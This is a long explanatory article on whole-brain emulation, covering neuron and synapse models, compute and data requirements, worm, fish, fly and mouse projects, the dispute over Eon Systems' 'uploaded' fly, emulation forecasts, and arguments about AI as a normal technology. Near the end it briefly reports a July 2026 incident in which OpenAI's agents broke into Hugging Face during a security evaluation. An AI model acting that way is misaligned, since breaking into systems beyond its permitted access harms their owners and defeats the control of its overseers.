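V is the voltage, V₀ its resting value, I the incoming current and R the resistance of the cell's membrane. The time constant τ measures how slowly the charge leaks. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets.

Suppose the resting voltage is −70 millivolts, the threshold is −50 and τ is 20 milliseconds. If R × I is 30 millivolts, the voltage climbs towards −40 and crosses the threshold after 20 × ln(30/10), or 22 milliseconds, so the neuron fires about 45 times a second. If R × I is 15, the voltage never rises above −55 and the neuron does not fire.

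A multi-compartment model divides the neuron into connected sections, each with its own voltage and often its own ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through the membrane. The divisions can matter because two signals that arrive together on one branch may set off a local response that they wouldn't produce on separate branches. A point neuron can't represent this difference. Some models use thousands of sections, but two to five may often be enough.

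The simplest model of a synapse is a fixed number for how strongly one neuron's spikes affect the next neuron. In more realistic models, synapses also weaken temporarily with use, because each spike uses up some of the synapse's chemical transmitter, which takes time to recover. Plasticity adds lasting changes in synapse strength, which neuroscientists think underlie learning. Under one common rule, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires up to tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens if it fires just after.

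### Ten thousand updates a second

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running a human brain in real time would take about 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. Multiplying their figures for one neuron by 86 billion, and adding the synapses, gives roughly these requirements at two levels of detail:

| | Point neurons, simple synapses | Five-section neurons, synapses that tire |
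|---|---|---|
| Neurons alone, FLOP per second | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Neurons and synapses, FLOP per second | About 10¹⁹ | About 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Memory | 1.3 petabytes | 2.6 petabytes |

Synapses account for nearly all the computation because such models usually update each one 10,000 times a second. With 164 trillion synapses and eight operations per update, the total is 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. This is about 10,000 times Carlsmith's central figure for matching the brain's performance.

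The largest AI data centres can in theory reach 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, but moving the data between chips takes longer than the arithmetic. In 2024 a group led from Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, at best 65 times slower than real time. Programs could avoid much of the computation by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives, since many human neurons fire only a few times a second.

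Hardware therefore looks manageable at either of these levels. It wouldn't be if an emulation needed far finer detail, for which the roadmap's estimates reach 10³⁰ FLOP per second, a hundred billion times as much.

### The missing data

Schons considers data a bigger obstacle than computing power. A chip from the 1980s could simulate about 2,000 simple neurons, yet nobody has a fully convincing model of a worm with 300 neurons.

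In the point neuron equation, the current and the resistance appear only as the product R × I, so a neuron with twice the resistance and half the current fires at the same times. A researcher who records only the spikes can't tell the two apart. Injecting a known extra current would reveal the difference, but an emulation would require doing this, or inferring the answer another way, for billions of neurons. Schons estimates that even a simple model neuron has between 100 and 10,000 adjustable numbers. At 10,000, a human brain would have about 10¹⁵, nearly a thousand times as many as the largest AI models of 2025.

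A connectome supplies some of these numbers. In the mouse cortex, for example, a synapse's size predicts its strength well. But an electron microscope image reveals little about a neuron's receptors and ion channels, which affect how it responds. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to record neural activity in small animals and then map the same animals' brains, learn to predict a neuron's activity from its shape and chemistry, and apply those predictions to larger brains. The plan is sensible, but it works for people only if the relationships found in small animals also hold in human neurons.

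The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?* (2026) describes a review led by Ruohan Zhang, which similarly concludes that the quality of a copy depends on how much of the living brain researchers can measure. Simulating more neurons doesn't make up for missing measurements.

### Why learning is harder than firing

Neither of the models in the table can form lasting memories. Adding long-term plasticity would take more memory and computation, but the larger difficulty is finding the right rules.

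Small errors in firing can correct themselves. With steady input and no spikes, a voltage error in the point neuron above shrinks to 1 per cent of its original size in 92 milliseconds. But errors in a learning rule can build up. If a rule strengthens some synapses by an extra 1 per cent each day and nothing corrects it, after a year they will be 38 times as strong as they should be. Real brains have ways of limiting such growth, which an emulation would also have to get right.

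Researchers also have much less evidence about learning. They can watch a neuron fire thousands of times in an afternoon, but mapping every synapse with a microscope destroys the tissue, so they can observe only one moment of a process that continues for years. Lasting changes depend on gene activity, hormones and other chemical signals, possibly hundreds of them. Sensors exist for only about 12 to 15 of the substances that adjust how neurons respond.

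Small chemical differences can matter a lot. Some sedatives stop people from forming new memories but leave them able to hold a conversation. An emulation whose neurons fire accurately but whose learning rules are slightly wrong might talk convincingly for ten minutes but become a different person over several months. To find such errors, researchers would have to train many animals for weeks, scan their brains and check whether emulations given the same training changed in the same way.

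## How far has brain emulation got in animals?

No whole-brain model yet learns as the real animal does, so nobody can test an emulation's memory over several months. Researchers are still working on simpler behaviours, such as how a worm crawls towards food or how a fly cleans its antennae. The table shows the state of the field in September 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
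|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system | About 150 |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80,000 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³, or 0.2 per cent of the brain | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, or less than a millionth of the brain | Hundreds |

### Forty years with a worm

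In 1986 John White and colleagues published the wiring of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm one millimetre long. The work took 15 years, much of it spent tracing neurons on printed images with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells.

No one has yet built a convincing digital worm, partly because researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few of a real worm's neurons. Many of these neurons vary their voltage smoothly instead of firing spikes. One group activated neurons one at a time with light and watched the others respond, testing 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that researchers could not have predicted from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act beyond the synapse.

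Recordings of neural activity are too sparse to fill these gaps. The best recordings cover half the neurons for about 16 minutes per worm, at fewer than two images a second. Combining data from different worms also introduces errors, because up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a detailed simulated worm body and a set of neuron models, borrowing many ion channel values from other species. The simulated worm can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals travel only from the neurons to the body, so the worm can't react to what it touches or smells.

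In BAAIWorm, a Chinese model from 2024, a virtual worm senses food and zigzags towards it, and its movement changes what it senses next. The model has 136 detailed neurons, and its developers checked five of them against electrical recordings from real cells. They then adjusted the synapses until the neurons' activity rose and fell together as it does in real worms. Because they adjusted the synapses to produce this match, the match is weak evidence that the synapses are right. The model leaves out the worm's other 164 neurons and every behaviour except the zigzag.

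Another group trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modelling the biology. The networks could predict the worms' neural activity about 14 seconds ahead. The predictions improved with more data, at a rate that implies predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

### Predicting a fish's next second

A zebrafish larva is transparent, so researchers can film nearly its whole brain through a microscope. For the ZAPBench benchmark, they recorded over 70,000 neurons in one fish for two hours while showing it nine kinds of visual scene, such as moving stripes and flashes of light. They also imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. When they finish tracing the neurons in these images, anyone will be able to compare the activity and wiring of the same vertebrate brain.

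Each competing model receives a stretch of recorded activity and predicts what comes next. Developers train it on 70 per cent of the recording from eight scenes, then test it on unseen stretches and on the ninth scene. Its score is the average difference between predicted and actual brightness. A model that worked directly from the video beat models that used each neuron's separate record, but only when all of them were given a short stretch of past activity. Training the video model on two other fish as well did not help.

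ZAPBench should show whether knowing the wiring improves predictions. A separate study offers some evidence that it will. Researchers modelled about 3,000 brainstem neurons from the wiring of one fish, and the model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish. But even a perfect ZAPBench score wouldn't establish an emulation, because one image a second is about a hundred times too slow to track the fastest neurons.

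### What a fly's wiring predicts

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model with almost no further information. They used the leaky integrate-and-fire equation for every neuron and set the strength of each connection with a simple rule:

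strength = W × number of synapses × (+1 or −1)

The sign is positive if the sending neuron excites others and negative if it inhibits them. Software had inferred which neurons do which from the microscope images. If one neuron makes 20 excitatory synapses onto a target and another makes 5 inhibitory ones, a spike from the first pushes the target up by 20W and a spike from the second pulls it down by 5W. The researchers fitted only W, which is the same for the whole brain. They chose it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a motor neuron for the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube, fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

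They then stimulated or silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies, mostly on feeding and antennal grooming. The model's predictions were correct in 91 per cent of 164 comparisons. Adjusting one number could not produce that many correct predictions, so the wiring must hold much of the information.

The score is weaker evidence about the rest of the brain, because the circuits for feeding and antennal grooming are among the fly's best understood. The model's neurons are silent unless something stimulates them, and the model has no hunger, hormones or learning. The percentage also depends on which experiments were used to test the model. If, say, 80 per cent of them had found no effect, a model that always predicted "no effect" would have scored 80 per cent.

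Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the fly's visual system using 64 types of cell, about 45,000 neurons, with connections taken from partial wiring maps. They didn't know the cells' electrical properties, so they estimated them by training the model to detect motion in clips from an animated film, with all cells of one type sharing the same values. Although they trained the model only on this task, its neurons responded much like real ones, including cells that respond most strongly to movement in one direction. When they altered the wiring or swapped excitation and inhibition, the model performed worse, which is good evidence that the wiring mattered.

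A model trained on behaviour, without data on the brain's wiring, is a weaker guide to neural activity. A third group recorded 459 pairs of courting flies, silencing one type of visual neuron at a time, and trained a model to reproduce the males' movements and songs. The model's internal activity had a correlation of only 0.35 with recordings from real neurons.

### From a cubic millimetre to a whole human brain

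The MICrONS consortium mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, after recording the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same region of the living mouse. By January 2025 people had corrected the tracing of about 1,700 axons. An artificial network trained on such recordings can predict how the neurons will respond to new films, but its internal connections are not those of the mouse's brain.

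The Allen Institute built a more biologically detailed model, with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. Its firing rates resembled recordings from mice. A later study found that its pattern of electrical currents across the layers of cortex did not, and the researchers had to change the model's connections to improve the match. A model can therefore produce realistic firing rates even when its connections are wrong.

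The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland tried to work around the lack of a wiring map. Its researchers filled a virtual block of rat cortex with computer-generated neurons, connected them where their branches came close together, and then removed connections until the density of synapses matched measurements. Their most recent large model has 4.2 million neurons and reproduces several laboratory results. But its wiring matches real wiring only statistically, and many other combinations of settings could produce similar activity.

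Henry Markram, who led Blue Brain, said in 2009 that a model of the human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which he helped to found, ran from 2013 to 2023 and did not produce one. It did support work that is worthwhile for neuroscience, including simulation software and specialised computers, and one of its tools for modelling whole brains is in a large clinical trial.

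The Fudan simulation has as many neurons as a human brain, but it also relies on inferred wiring. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, used scans of the group's leader, Jianfeng Feng. They divided the scanned brain into small blocks and gave each a number of neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They used a scan that follows nerve fibres to estimate how likely two blocks were to be connected. The computer then drew the 47.8 trillion individual connections at random using those probabilities.

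The large model has about 830,000 neurons in an average block of cortex, but a brain scanner measures only one combined signal per block, so the researchers couldn't set each synapse separately. They adjusted a smaller model of 200 million neurons to follow Feng's scans, then drew the large model's synapse strengths from the same distributions. At rest, the simulated and real signals had an average correlation of 0.93, but the researchers had tuned the model to follow those signals.

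In a harder test, which used a visual task, the researchers fitted the activity of the brain region that receives visual signals and let the rest of the model respond. The average correlation was 0.53 across the brain and 0.35 in the brainstem. The model's activity also predicted the volunteer's ratings of 30 pictures with a correlation of 0.575, accounting for about a third of the variation in the ratings.

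At its slowest, the simulation takes 119 seconds to calculate one second of brain activity. It gives neurons at most 1,000 incoming synapses on average, whereas real neurons can have 10,000, and its synapses can't change through learning. Even on a faster computer it wouldn't be an emulation of Feng, because a scan this coarse can't capture the connections that hold his memories.

### "We've uploaded a fruit fly"

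In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the start-up Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly beside a flickering display of a brain. The fly walked across sand towards slices of banana, stopped to clean itself and then ate. A couple of days later the company's head, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Millions of people saw the posts. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported that the emulation covered over 125,000 neurons. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* put the accuracy of the underlying brain model at 95 per cent, although Shiu's comparisons with real flies gave 91 per cent.

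The company explained its method in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Its engineers, who included Shiu, had joined his brain model to NeuroMechFly, a virtual body with 87 joints that another laboratory had built from X-ray scans. The two ran in a loop:

1. Something happens to the body, such as a leg touching sugar or dust landing on the antennae, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons.
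2. The brain model calculates how that activity spreads over the next 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads a few descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the body, and converts their activity into commands such as "turn left" or "groom".
4. The body acts on the commands for 15 milliseconds. This changes what it senses, and the loop begins again.

The brain model moved the legs indirectly, by sending commands to separate controllers that engineers had already trained to imitate real flies. One descending neuron set the walking speed and two others steered, while the controllers coordinated the six legs. The model included none of the thousands of nerve cord neurons that do this coordination in a real fly.

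In its explanation, Eon Systems compared the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let you predict where the car will go without modelling the engine. It used only a handful of the more than 1,000 such neurons, and its engineers chose by hand how strongly each should affect the body. The company said activity in the visual system was "somewhat decorative", with little influence on behaviour, and that the work did not prove that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

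Critics objected mainly to the word "uploaded". *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, a Substack essay, says a short script could replace the connectome and the video would look much the same. The script would make the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that the body's controllers can turn even a badly timed signal into a neat step. The virtual fly described in Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* could already walk and fly without a brain model, using an artificial network trained only to copy real flies' movements.

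Andregg told The Verge that he did not consider uploading "a binary concept" and that it had different levels. Researchers do grade models by how much biology they include, so he has a point. But *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that if any model with real wiring counts as a partial upload, Shiu's model was one before Eon gave it a body. Most people who read Andregg's post would have thought he meant that a particular fly was now living in a computer. The demonstration did not achieve that, though both critiques accept that it was a useful piece of engineering.

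### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Neuroscientists at the University of Washington responded with a deliberately absurd experiment. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected a model of the worm's nervous system to the body of a virtual fly, even though worms have no legs. They left the worm network unchanged and linked it to the body through an artificial network, which they trained with reinforcement learning. The training rewarded movements that resembled a real fly's, and the virtual fly walked.

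A simplified example shows how this can happen. A walking fly moves its legs in two alternating groups of three. Suppose the activity of one worm neuron rises and falls at about the speed of a fly's steps, like the curve sin(t). The trained network can produce the right alternation by sending sin(t) to three of the legs and −sin(t) to the other three. The worm's wiring supplies only the rhythm, and training determines which signal each leg receives.

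The journal eLife published the work with comments from three reviewers, who welcomed the warning but wanted more evidence for it. One asked the researchers to shuffle the worm's wiring, or replace it with a random network, and see whether the fly still walked. Without that comparison, nobody knows whether the worm's wiring contributed anything. Two reviewers pointed out that it may have helped, because worms crawl rhythmically and a fly's walk also depends on rhythmic circuits. The worm's wiring might not work for a task such as navigating by sight.

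A reviewer also asked how the researchers would have known that the model was meaningless if they had used a fly's brain instead. Nobody would have found the result absurd, but the walking would have been no better as evidence. Another reviewer doubted that adding biological detail would be enough to fix such models, and cited "the failed Blue Brain mega-project" as a lesson.

The experiment doesn't reproduce Eon's work, because the Washington group trained the link between brain and body, whereas Eon's engineers set theirs by hand and used separately trained controllers. But in both cases part of the system had already been trained to move like a fly, so realistic walking can't show that the brain model is correct.

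### How to recognise an emulation

The field has no agreed tests for emulations, but Zanichelli and colleagues and the Carboncopies Foundation both want to test more than behaviour. A fly, for example, keeps track of its heading with a ring of neurons, and a patch of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. An emulated fly should have the same patch, moving in the same way. Its neurons should also behave realistically when it is doing nothing, and it should respond to sugar differently when it is hungry than when it is full.

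Researchers should then interfere with the brain and see whether the model predicts the result. Shiu's group did this for feeding and grooming. In a stricter test, researchers would choose neurons at random from the whole brain and publish the model's predictions before anyone experiments on real flies. That would stop them from testing only the circuits they already understand.

Every demonstration also needs a comparison with an incorrectly wired brain model. If a virtual fly walks just as well with shuffled wiring, we can't learn anything about the real wiring from its walking. Lappalainen's model passed a test of this kind, because it detected motion less well when the researchers changed the connections. Eon could run the same test by shuffling the connections in its brain model and leaving the body unchanged.

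To show that they had uploaded a particular animal, researchers would need an emulation that reproduces a trait distinguishing it from others of its species. Even genetically identical flies have individual habits, and some consistently prefer to turn left or right. Researchers could measure this preference in ten flies, scan their brains and ask a second team, who hadn't seen the results, to predict each fly's preference from its emulation. Guessing would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, compared with a 1 in 2 chance for a single fly, like the one whose brain FlyWire mapped.

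## When might a human brain be emulated, and would superhuman AI come first?

Nobody has emulated even a worm to this standard, so any date for a human brain is a long extrapolation. Forecasters have based their estimates on computer prices, the cost of each stage of the work and neuroscientists' opinions. Their dates range from the late 2040s to 2125, which is later than most forecasts for AGI.

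### When computers would be powerful enough

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power an emulation would need at each level of detail. They then extended the trend in computer prices to find when $1 million would buy that much. They assumed that performance per dollar rises tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers.

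| What the model includes | FLOP per second | Ordinary computers | Supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire, and their synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| Neurons in sections, with ion channels | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| Also the chemicals of metabolism | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

With a budget of $1 billion, the dates are 19 years earlier for ordinary computers and 11 years earlier for supercomputers. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if the level of detail in the second row is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one to two decades sooner.

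The supercomputer dates mistakenly start from Roadrunner, the fastest machine of 2008, as if it had cost $1 million, although the roadmap elsewhere puts its price at about $100 million. Correcting this adds two tenfold steps, or about seven years, so the first row moves from 2019 to 2026. The corrected trend has held up well. It implies that $1 million would buy nearly 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second in 2020. A hundred of the $10,000 chips in Carlsmith's report would have cost the same and together reached 10¹⁶, though only in less precise arithmetic, and that price excludes the rest of the computer.

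Sandberg and Bostrom did less well at predicting the obstacles. They thought a shortage of computing power, or of money for large scanning centres, was most likely to hold the field back. Money is still short, but Zanichelli and colleagues now consider experimental data a bigger barrier than hardware. Sandberg and Bostrom also saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately. As they expected, researchers have since mapped a fly's brain, but the map was not enough for an emulation.

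Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, warned that most forecasts cover only a fraction of the technologies emulation needs, so they could miss one that develops slowly. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, added scanning and neuroscience to the hardware forecast. His program generates 100,000 possible futures. For each, it randomly draws the level of detail required, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a path for computer prices. It also draws the year when serious work on scanning begins, and how long scanning and neuroscience then take. Emulation arrives once the hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready.

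In 20 per cent of the futures, computers never become good enough for emulation. In the rest, the median arrival date is 2064, and the middle half of the dates run from 2053 to 2080. The overall chance of emulation by 2064 is therefore 40 per cent. With a different set of past computer prices, the median moved five years earlier, to 2059, but the share of futures in which emulation never arrives rose to 51 per cent. Sandberg says that the failure rate shouldn't be taken as a serious estimate, and that the inputs are largely his own guesses.

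His model is more useful for showing how emulation might arrive. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, people will see emulated animals years before an emulated human. If neuroscience is the last, a breakthrough could come suddenly, when computers are already cheap enough to run many copies. The shortage of data makes the second case more likely than it looked in 2014.

### Adding up the remaining work

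Schons bases his dates on costs, technical trends and dozens of conversations with experts. He thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish between 2029 and 2034 for about $100 million. If that works, he expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Either could easily cost ten times as much. The mouse could also take ten years longer than he expects, and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would put a human emulation as late as the 2090s.

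Schons calls these figures optimistic, so the late 2040s shouldn't be read as his median. His budget for the human brain also depends on equipment getting cheaper. At today's prices, he estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion. In May 2026 the Allen Institute gave the same estimate of three to eight years for small animals and said a human emulation was probably a few decades away. This adds little independent support, because one of the institute's researchers helped write the report that Schons's estimates are based on.

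Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, has set a two-year target for a mouse. Schons thinks it would take about five years to map a mouse's wiring with the newest methods, before anyone fits a model to it. A US National Institutes of Health programme launched in 2023 aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Eon could perhaps have a model with mostly inferred wiring running in two years, but to build an emulation it would have to scan thirty times as much as that programme in less than half the time, and also find the missing data on how the neurons behave.

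### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Thirty-three were specialists in how brains store memories, and 279 had work listed at a computational neuroscience conference. The response rate was about 12 per cent among the specialists and 7 per cent among the others, and 230 people finished the survey. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that somebody would have emulated at least one worm, and did the same for a mouse and a human.

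The median date by which respondents gave emulation a 50 per cent chance was 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for the human. For the human, the median date was 2075 for a 10 per cent chance and 2200 for a 90 per cent chance. These dates are approximate because respondents chose from a list that went from 2095 to 2125, 2150, 2200 and "never". An answer of 2125 could therefore stand for any year from about 2110 to 2137. Only about one in ten respondents gave human emulation less than a 10 per cent chance of ever happening.

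| Forecast | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | About 2030 to 2040 | Before 2050, if ion channels are enough detail |
| Sandberg, 2014 | No date | 2064, if it ever happens |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024 survey | 2065 | 2125 |
| Schons, 2026 | 2030s, or ten years later | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
| Eon Systems, target | About 2028 | No date |

The neuroscientists and Schons disagree even about the smallest brains. Schons expects a fly or fish brain to be emulated by 2034, while the survey's median date for a worm, which has a few hundred times fewer neurons, is 2045. So different views about how hard it is to scale up can't fully explain the gap between their dates for a human brain. Part of the gap arises because they were asked to predict different things.

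### A human brain, or a particular person's?

The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain that behaves indistinguishably from the biological brain "on which it was based". For example, an emulated mouse would have to remember the mazes the original mouse had learned. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many animals to get enough data.

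Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished these targets in 2008. A species-generic emulation shows the full range of behaviour typical of the species and can learn as its members do. An individual emulation also keeps most of one brain's memories and skills, and resembles that brain more than any other. A generic human emulation might learn Portuguese or fall in love, but it wouldn't have any particular person's memories.

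How much harder the individual version would be depends on where memories are stored. Suppose researchers scan one woman's brain after her death and infer the rules for how neurons behave from recordings of other people's brains. If her memories depend only on which neurons connect and how strongly, the scan may contain them, and an accurate emulation would have them too. If they also depend on chemical details that the scan misses, the result might be a working human mind without her memories.

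In the survey, 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in the connections and their strengths, but respondents disagreed about how finely one would have to measure them. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked about a case like the woman's, in which an animal's brain had been perfectly preserved. The median respondent gave a 40 per cent chance that an emulation could in theory reproduce the animal's long-term memories. The median rose to 62 per cent if researchers had also recorded that animal's brain cells while it was alive. Such recordings would be much harder to get from a person.

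### The case that emulation would come first

The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known case that brain emulation would come first in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, in which an "em" is an emulated person. He compared the problem to moving an old program that nobody fully understands to a new kind of computer. Programmers can rewrite the program from scratch or make the new machine imitate the old one and run the program unchanged. Building AI is like rewriting the program, while brain emulation would let people use the mind's software without understanding it.

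Hanson also asked experienced AI researchers how far their own areas had moved towards human ability in the past 20 years. They typically said 5 to 10 per cent, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, whereas he expected emulation within about a century. He thought companies would then make many copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people. His forecast therefore depends on emulating particular people, which is the harder target.

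Both halves of the argument have weakened. AI Impacts put a similar question to a much larger group of researchers, and their answers implied that the median area would reach human level in about 19 years. Hanson was comparing emulation with AI that people would have to work out piece by piece, but developers found another shortcut in language models, which learn a great deal of what people know from text without anyone having to understand how a brain does it. Copying the brain also requires more understanding than his analogy suggests. To imitate an old computer, a programmer needs to know exactly what each of its instructions does, but neuroscientists don't yet know the rules by which synapses change.

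### Why most forecasts now put AI first

AI has far more money and people behind it than brain emulation does. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, everyone who works specifically on brain emulation would fit in one workshop room. They estimate that basic neuroscience has received about $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are together investing about $0.5 billion every six hours this year, mostly to build computing capacity for AI.

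More money would help, but emulation has to proceed in stages. Researchers need a convincing emulation of a fly or fish to learn which data matter before they spend $1 billion on emulating a mouse, and they need a convincing mouse emulation before they scan a human brain. An AI company can test an idea on a small model in days, while brain researchers have to wait for tissue to absorb chemicals and for animals to learn.

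The surveys also suggest that superhuman AI will come first. In late 2024, AI researchers put HLMI in 2042 and neuroscientists put human emulation in 2125. The neuroscientists' typical answer gives emulation a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2075, so on that view the chance that it arrives by then and before superhuman AI is at most 10 per cent. The order is less certain for somebody who thinks AGI is several decades away and accepts Schons's optimistic dates for emulation. Emulation could also come first if governments stopped AI development for a long time but allowed brain research to continue.

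The two survey dates are hard to reconcile. If both were right, machines better than any neuroscientist would exist for 83 years before anybody emulated a human brain. The neuroscientists probably weren't assuming they would have such help. Anyone who expects AGI by the 2040s should therefore expect emulation well before 2125, if people still want it.

### How much time could AI save?

Schons doubts that AI will shorten his dates much. He expects it to save a lot of time at some stages, but thinks these gains won't multiply across dozens of interdependent steps, many of them limited by chemistry or by skills that take years to learn. That view is reasonable if AI serves as a research assistant, but less convincing if it could run the whole programme, design the equipment and direct thousands of robots.

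A memo posted online in 2026 estimates how long emulation would take if AGI arrived tomorrow. It assumes that tracing neurons and correcting the traces would take negligible effort, which leaves the physical work. An expansion microscope of the kind used in the best recent demonstration could image about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, so one microscope would need roughly 900,000 years to image a human brain. Optics 56 times faster already exist, but not yet at the necessary resolution. If engineers could achieve that speed and resolution together, 16,000 microscopes could image the brain in a year.

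Before scanning a person, researchers would also have to measure how neurons change and try the whole process on a mouse. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature, and preparing the brain tissue takes several weeks. The memo estimates a total of about six months if everything works the first time, and more realistically over a year. These estimates are rough, and an AI model helped with the text and wrote most of the appendices that contain the detailed figures. A year is therefore better read as a rough minimum than as a forecast.

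Testing could easily take longer. To find out whether an emulated mouse learns correctly over three months, researchers need real mice that have been learning for three months, and AI can't shorten that time. Four rounds of corrections would take a year on their own. Scanning also destroys the brain, so a team that later found it had missed an important protein would have to start again with another brain.

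There might also be little demand for emulations. Schons estimates that even a simple emulation of a human brain would need about 20,000 graphics chips. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour, and companies with AGI could get the same work done for less. Some people would still want emulation for medical research, or in the hope of surviving their own deaths. But those hoping to survive would need an emulation of themselves in particular, and they would have to trust the scan before anyone could show that it had kept their memories.

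## Why do some researchers expect AI to be an ordinary technology?

A technology can work and still spread slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to spread slowly. They think its large effects on the economy will take decades to arrive, even if AI systems keep improving quickly.

In Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, a "normal" technology can still be important and hard to predict. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and think it could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines now do most physical work. People would then mainly specify and supervise what AI does. In a guide published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they point out that AI companions took most observers by surprise, while the manipulation of elections that many people had predicted had not happened by September 2025.

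These researchers offer advice as well as a forecast. They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, which gives companies, professions and governments many chances to influence the result. They decline to describe the world of 2035 because they think it depends on choices nobody has made yet. Their core claim is only that we should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, and they call it almost tautological. No evidence could support or weaken a claim that broad, but their forecast of slow change and their reasons for it can be tested.

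A July 2026 incident challenges one of those reasons. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation, so the harm didn't depend on any customer adopting them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving agents a route to the internet is a kind of deployment, and that tighter outside controls would have prevented the attack.

### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank, divides the path from invention to social change into four stages:

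| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Product development | A code editor with AI | Experiments on how much it helps users | Fitting a general method to a particular job, and making it reliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it, and safety |
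| Adaptation | Products tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Changing organisations, laws and habits |

A hypothetical example shows why Narayanan and Kapoor worry less than others about the speed of invention. Suppose a capability takes one year to invent, two to turn into a good product, three for early users to master and ten for organisations and laws to adapt to, 16 years in total. If invention becomes ten times as fast, the total falls only to 15.1 years. But if AI also makes each of the later stages twice as fast, the total falls to 7.6 years. Their forecast therefore depends on the later stages staying slow.

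The blogger Scott Alexander, who also worked on AI 2027, and his colleagues responded in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They accept that herding could slow AI research, as it did when the field neglected neural networks for decades. But they see no sign of this in the field's current pace, and they expect AI to take over the research.

### A motor in place of the steam engine

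Factory electrification is the main precedent for slow adaptation. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. When owners first tried electricity, many replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts and belts. They gained little, according to an O'Reilly interview about the four stages. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them rearrange the factory around the flow of work.

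Devine (1983) found that around 1900, some 16 years after a factory first used an electric motor, steam engines still supplied about 80 per cent of the power that drove machinery. Electricity had overtaken steam by 1920 and supplied about 78 per cent by 1929.

The comparison with factory electrification is weaker for equipment than for organisation. A factory owner had to buy motors and often rebuild the factory, while a law firm can start using AI by opening an account. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that companies can now deploy a new capability almost instantly, but opening an account doesn't by itself change how the law firm divides its work, trains its juniors or bills its clients.

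### How fast is AI spreading?

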